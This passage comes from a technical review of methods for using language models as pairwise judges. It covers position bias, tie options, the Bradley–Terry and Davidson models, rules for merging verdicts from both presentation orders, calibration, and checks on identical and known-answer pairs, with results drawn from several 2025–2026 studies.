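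Landesberg then had GPT-5 compare 7,000 pairs directly and set the results beside its separate scores for the same pairs:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when there was no tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement when a tie counts as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The most informative pairs are the 3,662 in which the answers tied when scored separately, although the reference ranked one higher. Direct comparison named a winner on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. Over the whole test, accuracy rose from 66.3% on pairs with a small difference in reference scores to 94.1% on pairs with a large one. GPT-5 could answer "TIE" only if the answers were truly indistinguishable, so the format was close to forced choice.

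About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately bad answer, and these pairs raised recovery in both formats. The reference scores are also only a proxy for quality.

In a stricter test, comparing all six pairs among four answers recovered less than scoring each answer separately. Comparisons recovered 12.3% against 26.2% for scores with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% against 79.8% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. They also used more than twice as many tokens. A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts found the opposite, with 51.3% for comparisons and 20.7% for scores, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. GPT-5's separate scores recovered about 80% in the stricter test and 21% in the larger analysis, so the two must differ in more than the response format.

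The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. If a judge picks the better of two close answers in 66% of runs, then 34% of its runs disagree with the majority, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* would count the question as highly unstable. Yet if the runs are independent, the majority verdict of 11 runs would be right 87% of the time. Unstable verdicts can therefore contain information about which answer is better, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* had no outside standard that could have revealed it.

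Landesberg's result applies when the scoring format is too coarse to express differences that the judge can detect. The warning from *The Coin Flip Judge?* applies to a single verdict on a close pair. A designer can tell which case applies by having the judge compare pairs with tied scores directly, several times in both orders, and checking the stable winners against a few human verdicts.

### Grades and stated probabilities

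Asking judges how strong a preference is does not by itself prevent reversals. In Zarei and colleagues' forced-choice test, judges graded each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (significant) and were told to give very close pairs a 1, but they still reversed on 24% to 53% of pairs. The grades can help if judges reverse mainly on preferences they call slight, because an analyst can then give those verdicts less weight.

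A judge can express finer degrees of preference by giving a probability. For 490 pairs, Landesberg asked the judge how likely answer A was to be better, and compared the stated probability with the one the model assigned to the letter "A" when it had to pick an answer.

| Range of the judge's figure for A | A better, when the judge stated the figure | A better, when the figure came from the letter |
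|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 12% | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 41% | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 53% | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 46% | 36% |
| 0.8–1 | 76% | 61% |

The letter probabilities were overconfident. In the top range they averaged 0.98, but A was better in only 61% of those pairs. They were off by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.12 for the stated probabilities.

Even the stated probabilities that A was better were informative only below 0.2 or above 0.8. Between those values, A was better about half the time, regardless of the exact figure. In practice, the scale had three levels: probably A, probably B and too close to call. Its advantage over an "equal" option is that the designer can choose the cutoffs for "too close" after the judging.

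### An "equal" option with and without reflection

With an "equal" option, judging a pair in both orders has four kinds of result:

- The same option wins both times. The share of such pairs is called winner coverage.
- The judge picks the same position both times, which is a same-slot reversal.
- The judge answers "equal" in one order and picks a winner in the other.
- The judge answers "equal" in both orders.

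Zarei and colleagues add the second and third kinds together to get total order disagreement. A verdict of "equal" in both orders counts as consistent, although it gives no winner.

Adding an "Equal" option to the plain question of which summary is better increased total disagreement between the two presentation orders in six of eight combinations of judge and prompt layout. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's same-slot reversals (choosing the same slot in both orders) fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but it answered "Equal" in only one order on another 26.4%, bringing total disagreement to 39.2%. In the same layout, DeepSeek-V3.1's reversals rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, even though it almost never answered "Equal".

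The researchers then had the judges compare the summaries separately on four criteria: factual consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some runs, the judge first wrote a reflection on each summary, a short analysis covering every criterion. It analyzed the summaries one at a time, without naming a winner, and used the same two reflections whichever summary came first in the comparison. The table compares results without separate criteria or reflections, with separate criteria alone, and with both.

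| Judge and layout | Disagreement, neither | Winner coverage, neither | Disagreement, both | Winner coverage, both | "Equal" in both orders, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 73.8% | 26.2% | 36.0% | 13.4% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, summaries first | 82.2% | 17.8% | 36.4% | 8.9% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 40.3% | 59.7% | 18.2% | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, summaries first | 49.9% | 50.1% | 27.8% | 13.2% | 59.1% |
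| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 32.8% | 67.2% | 11.4% | 25.0% | 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, summaries first | 34.1% | 65.9% | 12.1% | 23.6% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 40.3% | 59.7% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, summaries first | 37.5% | 62.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% | 57.8% |

Allowing both ties and degrees of preference cut total disagreement by 44% to 65% in all eight settings, while allowing only one of them sometimes raised it. But allowing both also reduced winner coverage in every setting, by about half for GPT-4o-mini and by more than half for the other judges.

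Using judgment by criterion without "Equal" or reflection as the baseline overstates the improvement, because that method produced more disagreement than the plain forced-choice question in seven of the eight settings. Compared with the plain question, the full procedure cut disagreement by 21% to 66% in seven settings and raised it from 28.0% to 36.0% in the eighth, GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

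As a rough estimate from the published figures, more frequent abstention alone would explain about three quarters of the drop in same-slot reversals. With reflection but no "Equal" option, GPT-OSS-120b reversed on 40.9% of comparisons with the article first. With "Equal" added, it picked a summary in both orders on only 27.8% of comparisons and reversed on 2.8%. If it had abstained at random, 40.9% of that 27.8% would still have been reversals, or 11.4% of all comparisons. Random abstention would therefore account for 29.5 of the 38.1 percentage points by which reversals fell.

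The same calculation accounts for 74% to nearly all of the fall across the eight settings. GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 abstained somewhat selectively. When they still picked a summary in both orders, they reversed their choice 7% to 21% of the time, compared with 31% to 45% without the "Equal" option. GPT-4o-mini's rate also fell, but only from 62–63% to 42–51%, which is close to chance.

Abstaining more often is an improvement if the summaries really were equal, which is plausible for some criteria. Capable models had written all the summaries, and GPT-5-mini called 98% of pairs equally fluent in both orders when the article came first. A judge forced to pick a winner on fluency may have guessed and happened to choose the same summary twice. The study has no human verdicts to confirm this.

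Averaging over the criteria also hides how much disagreement varies between them. With both additions, median disagreement was 4.0% for fluency but 42.7% for informativeness, the criterion on which summaries of equal length are most likely to differ. A designer who mainly cares about informativeness should therefore not expect disagreement as low as the averages in the table.

### How ties enter the Bradley–Terry model

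In 1970 Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, set out its properties. Write a for the strength of option i and b for that of option j, both as positive numbers, so that the quality gap Δ is the natural logarithm of a/b. The three outcomes then have probabilities in these proportions:

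i wins : j wins : tie = a : b : ν√(ab)

The parameter ν (nu) controls how common ties are. Two equally strong options tie with probability ν/(2 + ν), and ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows. Among comparisons with a winner, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose a judge compares chatbots i and j on 100 questions, and i wins 60, j wins 20 and 20 are ties. The model fits these results exactly with a = 3, b = 1 and ν = 1/√3, or about 0.58, which give win, loss and tie proportions of 3 : 1 : 1. The quality gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, and with this ν two equally good chatbots would tie on about 22% of questions. Counting each tie as half a win for each chatbot and fitting the plain model would instead give 70 wins against 30 and a gap of only about 0.85.

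Firth and colleagues note that if every option meets every other equally often, the Davidson model ranks them in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of ν. Half-wins therefore give the right order in such a design, even when they understate the gaps between options. In an unbalanced design, half-wins and the Davidson model can rank options differently.

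Using a single ν assumes that all judges are equally ready to call a tie. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called ties on pairs where GPT-5-mini often did, so an analyst who combines several judges should give each its own ν. Zhang and colleagues' model lets the readiness to tie vary by pair and includes a position term, so it can distinguish a close pair from a biased judge.

### Choosing a format by purpose

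An "equal" option is usually better than forced choice for auditing a judge, because forced choice makes indifference hard to distinguish from bias. The audit should report all four kinds of result, since a judge that always answers "equal" is useless even though its answers never change with the order. The audit should also test the wording of the tie instructions on pairs with known answers, because *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* found that stricter instructions can turn real differences into ties.

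When a program must pick one answer to show a user, a tie leaves the choice to chance. Forcing the judge to choose, or allowing ties only for indistinguishable answers, makes use of any difference the judge can detect. If the answers really are equal, either choice is harmless as long as the order of presentation is balanced.

Degrees of preference are useful when some pairs can receive more attention than others. A developer who collects training data can discard slight preferences, and an employer can send close cases to a person. Both should first check that the judge's strong preferences stay the same more often than its slight ones when the order of the two options is swapped.

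## Combining the verdicts from both orders

After judging a pair in both orders, the designer has two verdicts and usually needs one result. If both verdicts favour the same option, any sensible rule names it the winner. There are four common rules, which differ in how they treat reversals:

- Count a reversal as a tie, worth half a win to each option.
- Discard every pair on which the judge reverses.
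- Average the two probabilities that option i wins.
- Fit a Bradley–Terry model with a position term. For a single pair, this means averaging the two log-odds.

In the earlier example, the pair has a quality gap of Δ = 0.3 and the judge has a position effect of δ = 1. The judge picks the better option, i, with probability 0.786 when i comes first and 0.332 when it comes second. Without position bias, the probability would be σ(0.3) = 0.574, which is the value the designer wants to recover.

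Averaging the probabilities gives 0.559, slightly too low. Counting reversals as ties gives the same figure in the long run, because the judge picks i in both orders in 26.1% of cases and reverses in 59.6%, and 0.261 plus half of 0.596 is 0.559. Counting ties needs only one verdict per order, whereas averaging needs probabilities, estimated from repeated runs or read from the model's internal probability for each answer.

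Discarding reversals overstates i's win rate. The judge picks i twice in 26.1% of cases and j twice in 14.3%, so i wins 64.6% of the pairs that remain. The odds of two wins for i against two wins for j are e^(1.3) × e^(−0.7) = e^(0.6), because the position effect cancels while the gap of 0.3 is counted twice.

The log-odds, 1.3 and −0.7, average to exactly 0.3. The table shows how the results change with the strength of the position bias while the gap stays at 0.3.

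| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 1 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals as ties, or averaged probabilities | 0.574 | 0.559 | 0.514 |
| Reversals discarded | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| Averaged log-odds | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Share of pairs left after discarding | 51% | 40% | 9% |

Averaging the probabilities from both orders can produce different win rates for two judges with the same preference, and the judge with the stronger position bias will seem closer to neutral.

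On a single pair, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always give the same winner. The average probability that i wins exceeds one half only if i's log-odds in one order are greater than j's in the other, which makes i's average log-odds positive too. A designer who needs only a winner for each pair can use either method. The choice matters when the designer also needs the size of the preference, for example to compare judges or add up results over many pairs.

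### When averaging log-odds is not exact

The calculation gives the true gap only if coming first helps both options equally. Suppose the true gap is 0.3 in i's favor, and coming first adds 1 to i's log-odds but only 0.4 to j's. The log-odds for i are then 1.3 when i comes first and −0.1 when j does, and their average is 0.6, twice the true gap. Swapping the order cannot reveal this error, because a true gap of 0.6 with a constant position effect of 0.7 would produce the same two figures.

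Pooling questions causes another error when the position effect varies between them. Suppose the gap in log-odds is 0.3 on every question, but coming first adds 3 on half of the questions and subtracts 1 on the other half. Option i then wins 64.8% of questions when it comes first and 42.4% when it comes second. The log-odds of these pooled rates average 0.15, half the true gap. Such variation is realistic, since GPT-4o-mini's position effect seemed to vary from pair to pair in Zarei and colleagues' experiment.

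Average log-odds are also sensitive to small changes in probabilities near 0 or 1, where log-odds become infinite. Suppose a judge gives i a probability of 0.999 when i comes first and 0.0067 when it comes second. The log-odds are 6.9 and −5.0, so their average is 0.95 and i wins. If the analyst caps probabilities at 0.99 to avoid infinities, the average falls to −0.2 and j wins. The cap also changes the winner when the analyst averages probabilities, but that average moves only from 0.503 to 0.498, which correctly suggests a near tie.

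Such extreme values are common in some models but not in others. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, asked models which of two European political parties was more right-wing. For GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model from OpenAI, 74% of the probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

### Merging probabilities before choosing a verdict

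An analyst who has the judge's probabilities can choose a verdict in each order and then combine the verdicts, or average the probabilities across the two orders and then choose a verdict. The results can differ. Suppose the judge can answer that i is better, that i and j are equal, or that j is better. It gives these answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 when i comes first, and 0.40, 0.05 and 0.55 when i comes second. Combining the verdicts produces a tie, because i wins in one order and j in the other. Averaging the probabilities gives i 0.65, so i wins.

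*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two procedures on answers with known human preferences. The judge in the table, Llama-3.1-8B, is a small model from 2024 that wrote a short explanation before each verdict. Picking the correct winner earns one point, and calling a tie earns half a point. The squared error is 0 for a correct winner, 0.25 for a tie and 1 for a wrong winner, so it penalises confident mistakes.

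| Method | RewardBench, accuracy | RewardBench, squared error | MT-Bench, accuracy | MT-Bench, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely verdict, chosen before merging | 56.7% | 0.240 | 57.5% | 0.192 |
| Most likely verdict, chosen after merging | 73.1% | 0.265 | 78.1% | 0.222 |
| Average preference, calculated before merging | 73.2% | 0.207 | 78.2% | 0.144 |
| Average preference, calculated after merging | 73.2% | 0.222 | 78.1% | 0.155 |

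Merging first raised accuracy on RewardBench by 16 percentage points but increased the squared error. Judging from the published figures, choosing first left roughly three quarters of the pairs as ties. Merging first broke nearly all of these ties, and about 70% of the resulting picks were correct. Naming a winner instead of a tie improves accuracy if the judge is right more than half the time, but it reduces the squared error only if the judge is right more than 75% of the time.

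When swapping the order of the answers reversed the judge's verdict, the judge tended to be more confident in the order in which it was right. Counting these pairs as ties therefore discarded usable information about which answer was better.

The methods in the last two rows avoid the trade-off by averaging the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and keeping that number instead of a verdict. A slight preference therefore stays slight. Accuracy is about the same whether the analyst merges before or after, and the squared error is lower than with either way of choosing a single verdict.

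Merging the two verdicts helps only if their probabilities differ in strength. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's probabilities had an average standard deviation of just 0.002 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when it wrote an explanation first, compared with 0.065 when it answered directly. If a judge with so little spread reverses its verdict when the order is swapped, it is nearly certain both times, so the merged result depends on tiny differences. GPT-4o was also slightly more accurate on RewardBench without the explanation (90.5% against 88.6%, using the average preference), whereas Llama-3.1-8B did better with one.

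### A judge that always answers "B"

When the two orders are averaged, each option gets 50% whether the judge always answers "B" or considers the options equally good. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) shows how this can make surveys of models' values misleading.

They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two respectable values such as loyalty and fairness. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. The researchers summarised each model with an extremity score, the average over the dilemmas of

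2 × |P − 0.5|

where P is the share of answers that favour one designated option. The score is 0 if the two options always split the answers evenly and 1 if the model always picks the same option on each dilemma. Researchers often read a low score as a sign that a model has no strong preferences.

On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in each order. Each option was therefore chosen in half the trials, so P was exactly 0.5 even though the model gave the same letter every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and it picked the same option 93% of the time.

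Won and colleagues call the first pattern "position lock", which is a same-slot reversal measured over repeated runs. They count a dilemma as locked if the model chooses the same letter more often in both orders. If the two letters tie in either order, the dilemma does not count as locked.

Some dilemmas will look locked by chance. If a model is indifferent and answers at random, 20 answers contain more "A"s than "B"s with probability 0.412, the reverse with probability 0.412, and equal numbers with probability 0.176. The chance that the same letter leads in both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, so about 6 of the 18 dilemmas would look locked on average. A model with clear preferences can have fewer, because its letter changes with the order, and GPT-5.5 had none.

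DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas and Opus 4.8 on 11. Both counts are higher than chance would readily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which an indifferent model could produce. These three models also had the lowest extremity scores.

The researchers first queried the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line program and DeepSeek through a program for running agents. They then repeated the questions through the companies' direct interfaces, and again with reasoning allowed.

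| Model | Measure | Original program | Direct access | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Position lock | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Position lock | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Position lock | 1.00 | – | 0.22 |
| | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |

DeepSeek has no result in the middle column because it returned empty answers when it had no room to reason.

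For Opus 4.8, the share of locked dilemmas fell from well above the chance floor to near it, and then below it. A researcher surveying the model through the command-line program would have concluded that it was fairly neutral, while the same survey through the direct interface would have shown much stronger preferences. Won and colleagues conclude only that the low score was invalid, because it largely measured a preference for a letter. They do not treat either result as the model's true values.

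The results do not show that reasoning removed the lock in Opus 4.8. Its extremity rose when only the access changed and reasoning stayed off. Allowing reasoning then unlocked only three more dilemmas. Opus 4.8 reasoned in only 127 of 720 answers, and it never reasoned on nine of the dilemmas.

The program's hidden instructions may explain part of the change. When the researchers used direct access but added typical AI-agent instructions, the share of answers favouring an option shifted by an average of 17 percentage points per dilemma. But Opus 4.8's answers did not move closer to those it gave through the command-line program, so the specific cause remains unknown.

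Across the nine models, the correlation between position lock and extremity was −0.986, but much of this follows from how the two are defined. A fully locked dilemma has P = 0.5 and adds nothing to extremity, so a model's extremity is limited to about one minus its share of locked dilemmas. Eight of the nine models scored between 82% and 100% of that limit. Won and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are linked by definition and base their argument on the repeated tests instead.

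Extremity is more informative when measured only on the unlocked dilemmas. It was 0.62 for Opus 4.8 on its seven unlocked dilemmas and 0.87 for Sonnet 5 on its nine. These figures do not describe the full set, since each model may be unlocked on the dilemmas where its preferences are strongest.

Answers can also be missing or misread before they are combined. Opus 4.8 refused to choose in 74 of 720 answers through direct access, but never through the command-line program. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 answers, for example by writing that it could not reduce the choice to A or B. The researchers' software at first recorded a letter from such sentences as a choice, which made the dilemma look locked. They found the error because they had saved the full replies.

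If a judge always prefers the same letter, a model with a position term δ detects the lock because δ becomes very large. The model can miss a judge that locks on "A" for some pairs and "B" for others, because the two effects cancel in a single δ. Won and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the locked share next to any averaged score and comparing that share with the chance floor.

### What remains after discarding reversals

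Discarding reversals removes locked answers but also changes the mix of questions. Suppose the judge with δ = 1 compares two chatbots on 50 mathematics questions and 50 writing questions. Chatbot i is much better at mathematics (Δ = 3) and slightly worse at writing (Δ = −0.5). Without position bias, it would win 66.5% of the questions.

The judge gives a consistent verdict on 87% of the mathematics questions but only 42% of the writing questions. Dropping the inconsistent questions therefore leaves a set that is two thirds mathematics, and i wins 76% of that set. Counting reversals as ties instead gives i a score of 66.7%, almost exactly the right answer. This is partly luck, because the errors on the two kinds of question nearly cancel, but counting reversals as ties at least keeps the questions in their original proportions.

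With several judges, discarding verdicts that reverse with the order also gives more consistent judges more influence. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether judges favour answers from their own model family, shows both effects. It used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family judged answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts.

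The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of the pairs when the order was switched, and each reversal counted as half a win for each answer. With this scoring, judges gave answers from their own family an average score of 0.551 and answers from other families 0.483, a reported difference of 0.067. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the difference was 0.211, about three times as large.

Counting reversals as ties can hide a real preference. Suppose a Gemma judge slightly favours Gemma's answers but favours the first position much more strongly. It will reverse its verdict on most pairs, and each reversal adds zero to the measured family preference. The true preference may therefore be larger than 0.067.

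But 0.211 is not a corrected estimate. If reversals were spread evenly over judges and answers, removing them would raise the difference only to about 0.067/0.446 = 0.15. The rest of the increase arises because the remaining verdicts come from a different mix of judges and answers. Gemma reversed on 78.8% of its pairs and Qwen on 42.1%, so Qwen supplies roughly a third of the consistent verdicts and Gemma about an eighth, although each made a quarter of the comparisons. Qwen also contributes more than the other judges to the original difference, which falls from 0.067 to 0.037 without its verdicts.

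The figure of 0.211 is useful as a warning that the result depends on how the analyst treats reversals, but Awuni and colleagues describe it as neither a corrected estimate nor a bound. A study that reports results for consistent pairs should also give the share of pairs that remain for each judge and kind of question.

Discarding inconsistent pairs is easier to justify when each individual verdict needs to be reliable, as in training data, and nobody will use the remaining pairs to estimate a win rate. Even then, a consistent verdict can be wrong. In the example with Δ = 0.3, the judge picks the worse option in 35% of the pairs it judges consistently.

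### When order hardly affects the final scale

Reversals do little harm if they are rare and occur mostly on close pairs. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated an earlier study that ranked 1,402 survey answers by how much knowledge of interest rates they showed. Their judge, TypeSafe's typed decision model JEV, compared 28,040 pairs in both orders and could answer "equal".

JEV changed its verdict on 8.8% of the pairs on which it picked a winner both times. A Bradley–Terry scale built from one order correlated at 0.982 with a scale built from the other. The reversals were concentrated among uncertain verdicts:

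| Probability of JEV's chosen answer | Pairs | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

The row with the lowest probabilities contains a fifth of the pairs but about 84% of the reversals. JEV had three possible answers, so it could choose one with a probability below one half.

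Using both orders doubled the number of judgments JEV had to make but did not improve its agreement with human experts on this task either. JEV matched 80.0% of the experts' verdicts in the original order, 79.8% in the reversed order and 79.6% when the researchers averaged the two.

The second order did help GPT-6 Luna, whose probabilities were too extreme. On the pairs that experts had judged, its calibration error (the typical distance between its stated probability and how often it agreed with the experts) was 0.145 in single comparisons, compared with 0.071 for JEV. After averaging both orders, the two models' calibration errors were level.

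A high correlation between orders does not show that either scale is valid, and it would stay high even if position bias shrank all the gaps by the same proportion. JEV's position bias was also small, under 4 percentage points. A designer can test a few hundred pairs in both orders before deciding whether the rest need a second verdict.

### Models of judge error

More detailed models estimate how often a judge is wrong or how judges differ, or test whether one ranking can describe the verdicts.

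Li estimates a judge's error rate without knowing the correct answers. In the simplest version, the judge picks the worse text with the same probability ε on every comparison. Judging a pair in both orders then gives the right winner twice with probability (1 − ε)², the wrong winner twice with probability ε², and a different winner in each order with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Li scores each text by its wins minus its losses and measures how far the scores depart from those of a perfect ranking. Li then runs simulations with different values of ε to find the error rate that would produce the same departure.

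For GPT-4.1 mini's comparisons of 100 short poems, the method gave an error rate of 13%. At that rate, the judge would reverse its verdict on about 23% of pairs, but it did so on 39%, so the assumption of equal error rates does not fit. Errors probably fall mostly on close pairs, where they affect the ranking less, so 13% is a better measure of the damage to the ranking than of the chance that a given verdict is wrong.

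A second version allows one error rate when the better text comes first and another when it comes second. It needs repeated comparisons. For the poems, the estimated rates were 15.5% and 10.0%. These rates also imply reversals on only about 22% of pairs. At the low temperature Li used, repeated runs may mostly reproduce earlier errors instead of providing independent evidence.

Li found that a Bradley–Terry model with a position term gave less coherent estimates, often at the edge of the range searched. This is weak evidence against position-term models, because Li chose the position term that made the spread of the strengths as small or as large as possible, rather than the one that best fitted the verdicts. The term also measures a shift in log-odds, whereas ε is a probability of error, so the two need not agree.

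With several judges, each can have its own position effect. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, model the log-odds that judge j prefers a designated answer in pair i as

a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + random error

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference, a_j is how strongly judge j follows it, and b_j is the judge's general tendency towards the designated answer. The term δ_c is the effect on all judges of a change c, such as swapping the answers, and κ_jc is the extra effect on judge j. The fitting procedure pulls κ_jc towards zero, so the estimated effect for a judge with little data is close to the panel's.

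The researchers use the model to flag doubtful majority verdicts. A pair looks risky if the panel is divided, if a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' answers predict, or if changes such as swapping the order of the responses affect the result. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time. In the half of verdicts that the method rated safest, the error rate was 19.5%, compared with 22.2% for the best of the four alternatives.

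However, q_i measures what the judges agree on, which may not be correct. If every judge favours long answers, their shared preference includes that bias.

Adaptive repetition makes extra calls only for pairs on which the two orders disagree. For example, the designer can run each pair in both orders and repeat both runs until the judge picks the same option in both. With δ = 1, this takes about five calls on average when Δ = 0.3 and 2.3 when Δ = 3. Unlike discarding reversals, it keeps the close pairs in the set. But it still accepts only consistent verdicts, so when Δ = 0.3, i wins 64.6% of the time instead of 57.4%. The procedure also needs a limit on the number of repeats, because a judge at temperature 0 may repeat the same reversal every time.

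A single ranking may misdescribe a judge's verdicts even after the analyst has removed position effects. Suppose a judge ranks three chatbots in the order A, B, C on the 60% of questions where accuracy matters most, and in the order C, B, A on the 40% where style matters most. A beats B on 60% of questions, and B beats C on 60%. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies these odds and predicts that A will beat C on 69%, but A beats C on only 60%. A model with two hidden rankings fits the verdicts exactly, but it needs more data than a single ranking. Sorting the questions by type beforehand may reveal the same split more simply.

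## Checking the judge on pairs with known answers

If a judge cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones, no rule for combining verdicts can correct for that. A designer can test for this problem before the main evaluation by running the judge on pairs whose correct verdicts are known.

| Check | What the judge receives | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical pairs | Two exact copies, with "equal" allowed | Preferences that no difference in content can explain | Whether the judge notices real differences |
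| Stepped-gap pairs | Two answers separated by a known number of flaws or omissions | The smallest difference the judge detects | Whether it detects other kinds of difference |
| Swapped orders | The same pair in both orders | The effect of position, once repeats have shown how much is noise | Whether a stable choice is right |
| Exact repeats | The same prompt again | Random variation between runs | Bias or accuracy |

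A judge that always answers "equal" would pass every check except the one on stepped pairs. A trial with 100 identical pairs and 100 stepped pairs takes 400 calls if each identical pair runs once and each stepped pair runs three times, once in each order and once more as an exact repeat.

The trial should use the same kind of material as the main evaluation. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs but on 25.3% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues also recommend at least three repeat runs with caching turned off, because a cache can return a stored verdict instead of a new one.

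### Identical pairs

Food researchers have long tested people with placebo pairs, which are two samples of the same product. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) did this with potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Most consumers reported a preference between the identical samples, even though they could answer "no preference". Researchers can drop these consumers, but according to *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, that often leaves only 20–35% of the sample.

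Pairs of identical items can also serve as a baseline. If 60% of people state a preference between identical cookies, a similar figure for two different recipes is no evidence that people can tell them apart. Ennis and Ennis proposed a test for comparing results with such a baseline in 2012. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) show that this test gives too many false positives unless the baseline comes from a very large sample, and they identify two other tests that work well with samples of the usual size.

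AI judges often do better than people on identical pairs, but these results are weak evidence of how they handle different answers of equal quality. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three small judges 40 pairs of identical ordinary text. All three answered "tie" every time, so their baseline rate of naming a winner would have been zero. When two answers met the same requirements in different words, the same judges named a winner in 26% to 100% of verdicts.

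Blank answers should be counted separately. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of ordinary text but named a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or whitespace-only answers. Pooling the two groups gives a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 0% for ordinary text and 100% for blank answers. A program that rejects blank answers before judging avoids the problem.

Under forced choice, the judge cannot call an identical pair a tie, so the check can show only which position it favours.

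### Choosing the better of two answers

In their main study, Usami and colleagues tested whether judges that pass the identical-pair check can also find the better answer. They used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels one answer to each question as preferred and others as rejected. Seventeen questions came from each of six subsets, including factuality, mathematics and safety.

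For each question, the judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy and with a rejected answer. The preferred and rejected answers could differ in length by at most 20 words and 25%, so that the judge could not easily pick the better one by length. The median difference was 6.5 words. Because of this matching, the results cover only questions that had a rejected answer of similar length.

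The researchers set two thresholds in advance:

- On identical pairs, the results had to show with 95% confidence that the judge states a preference less than 5% of the time (.05).
- On pairs of different answers, the lower 95% confidence bound on the judge's success rate had to be at least 75% (.75). Ties, wrong choices and unreadable replies all counted as failures.

They describe both as working rules, not as limits that suit every application.

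Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B each judged the pairs under two prompts. Under the neutral prompt, the judge was to pick the better answer and could call a tie if the two were about equal. Under the strict prompt, it could pick a winner only if that answer had a "material quality advantage", and was to call a tie when the evidence was insufficient. Both judges called a tie on all 102 pairs of identical answers under both prompts. The table shows their 204 verdicts per prompt on pairs of different answers, with each pair shown in both orders.

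| Judge and prompt | Better answer | Tie | Worse answer | Unreadable | Success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 120 | 67 | 16 | 1 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 | 0 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 162 | 14 | 28 | 0 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

Both judges passed with the neutral prompt and missed the 75% threshold with the strict one. Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only half a percentage point, so the test did not settle whether this judge is useful. The strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's success rate from 87% to 46% with the pairs in one order, but only from 78% to 72% in the other.

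Whether the strict prompt is worse depends on how serious a tie is compared with a wrong verdict. If a wrong or unreadable verdict counts as 1 error and a tie counts as t, Qwen2.5-32B's total is 35 + t with the neutral prompt and 17 + 67t with the strict one, so the strict prompt is better only if t is below 0.27. A program that must show the user one answer has to break ties at random and will be wrong about half the time, so t is about 0.5 and the neutral prompt is better. A researcher who can send ties to a human expert cheaply might prefer the strict prompt. For Qwen3.6-35B, the strict prompt produced more ties and more wrong choices, so it was worse whatever the value of t.

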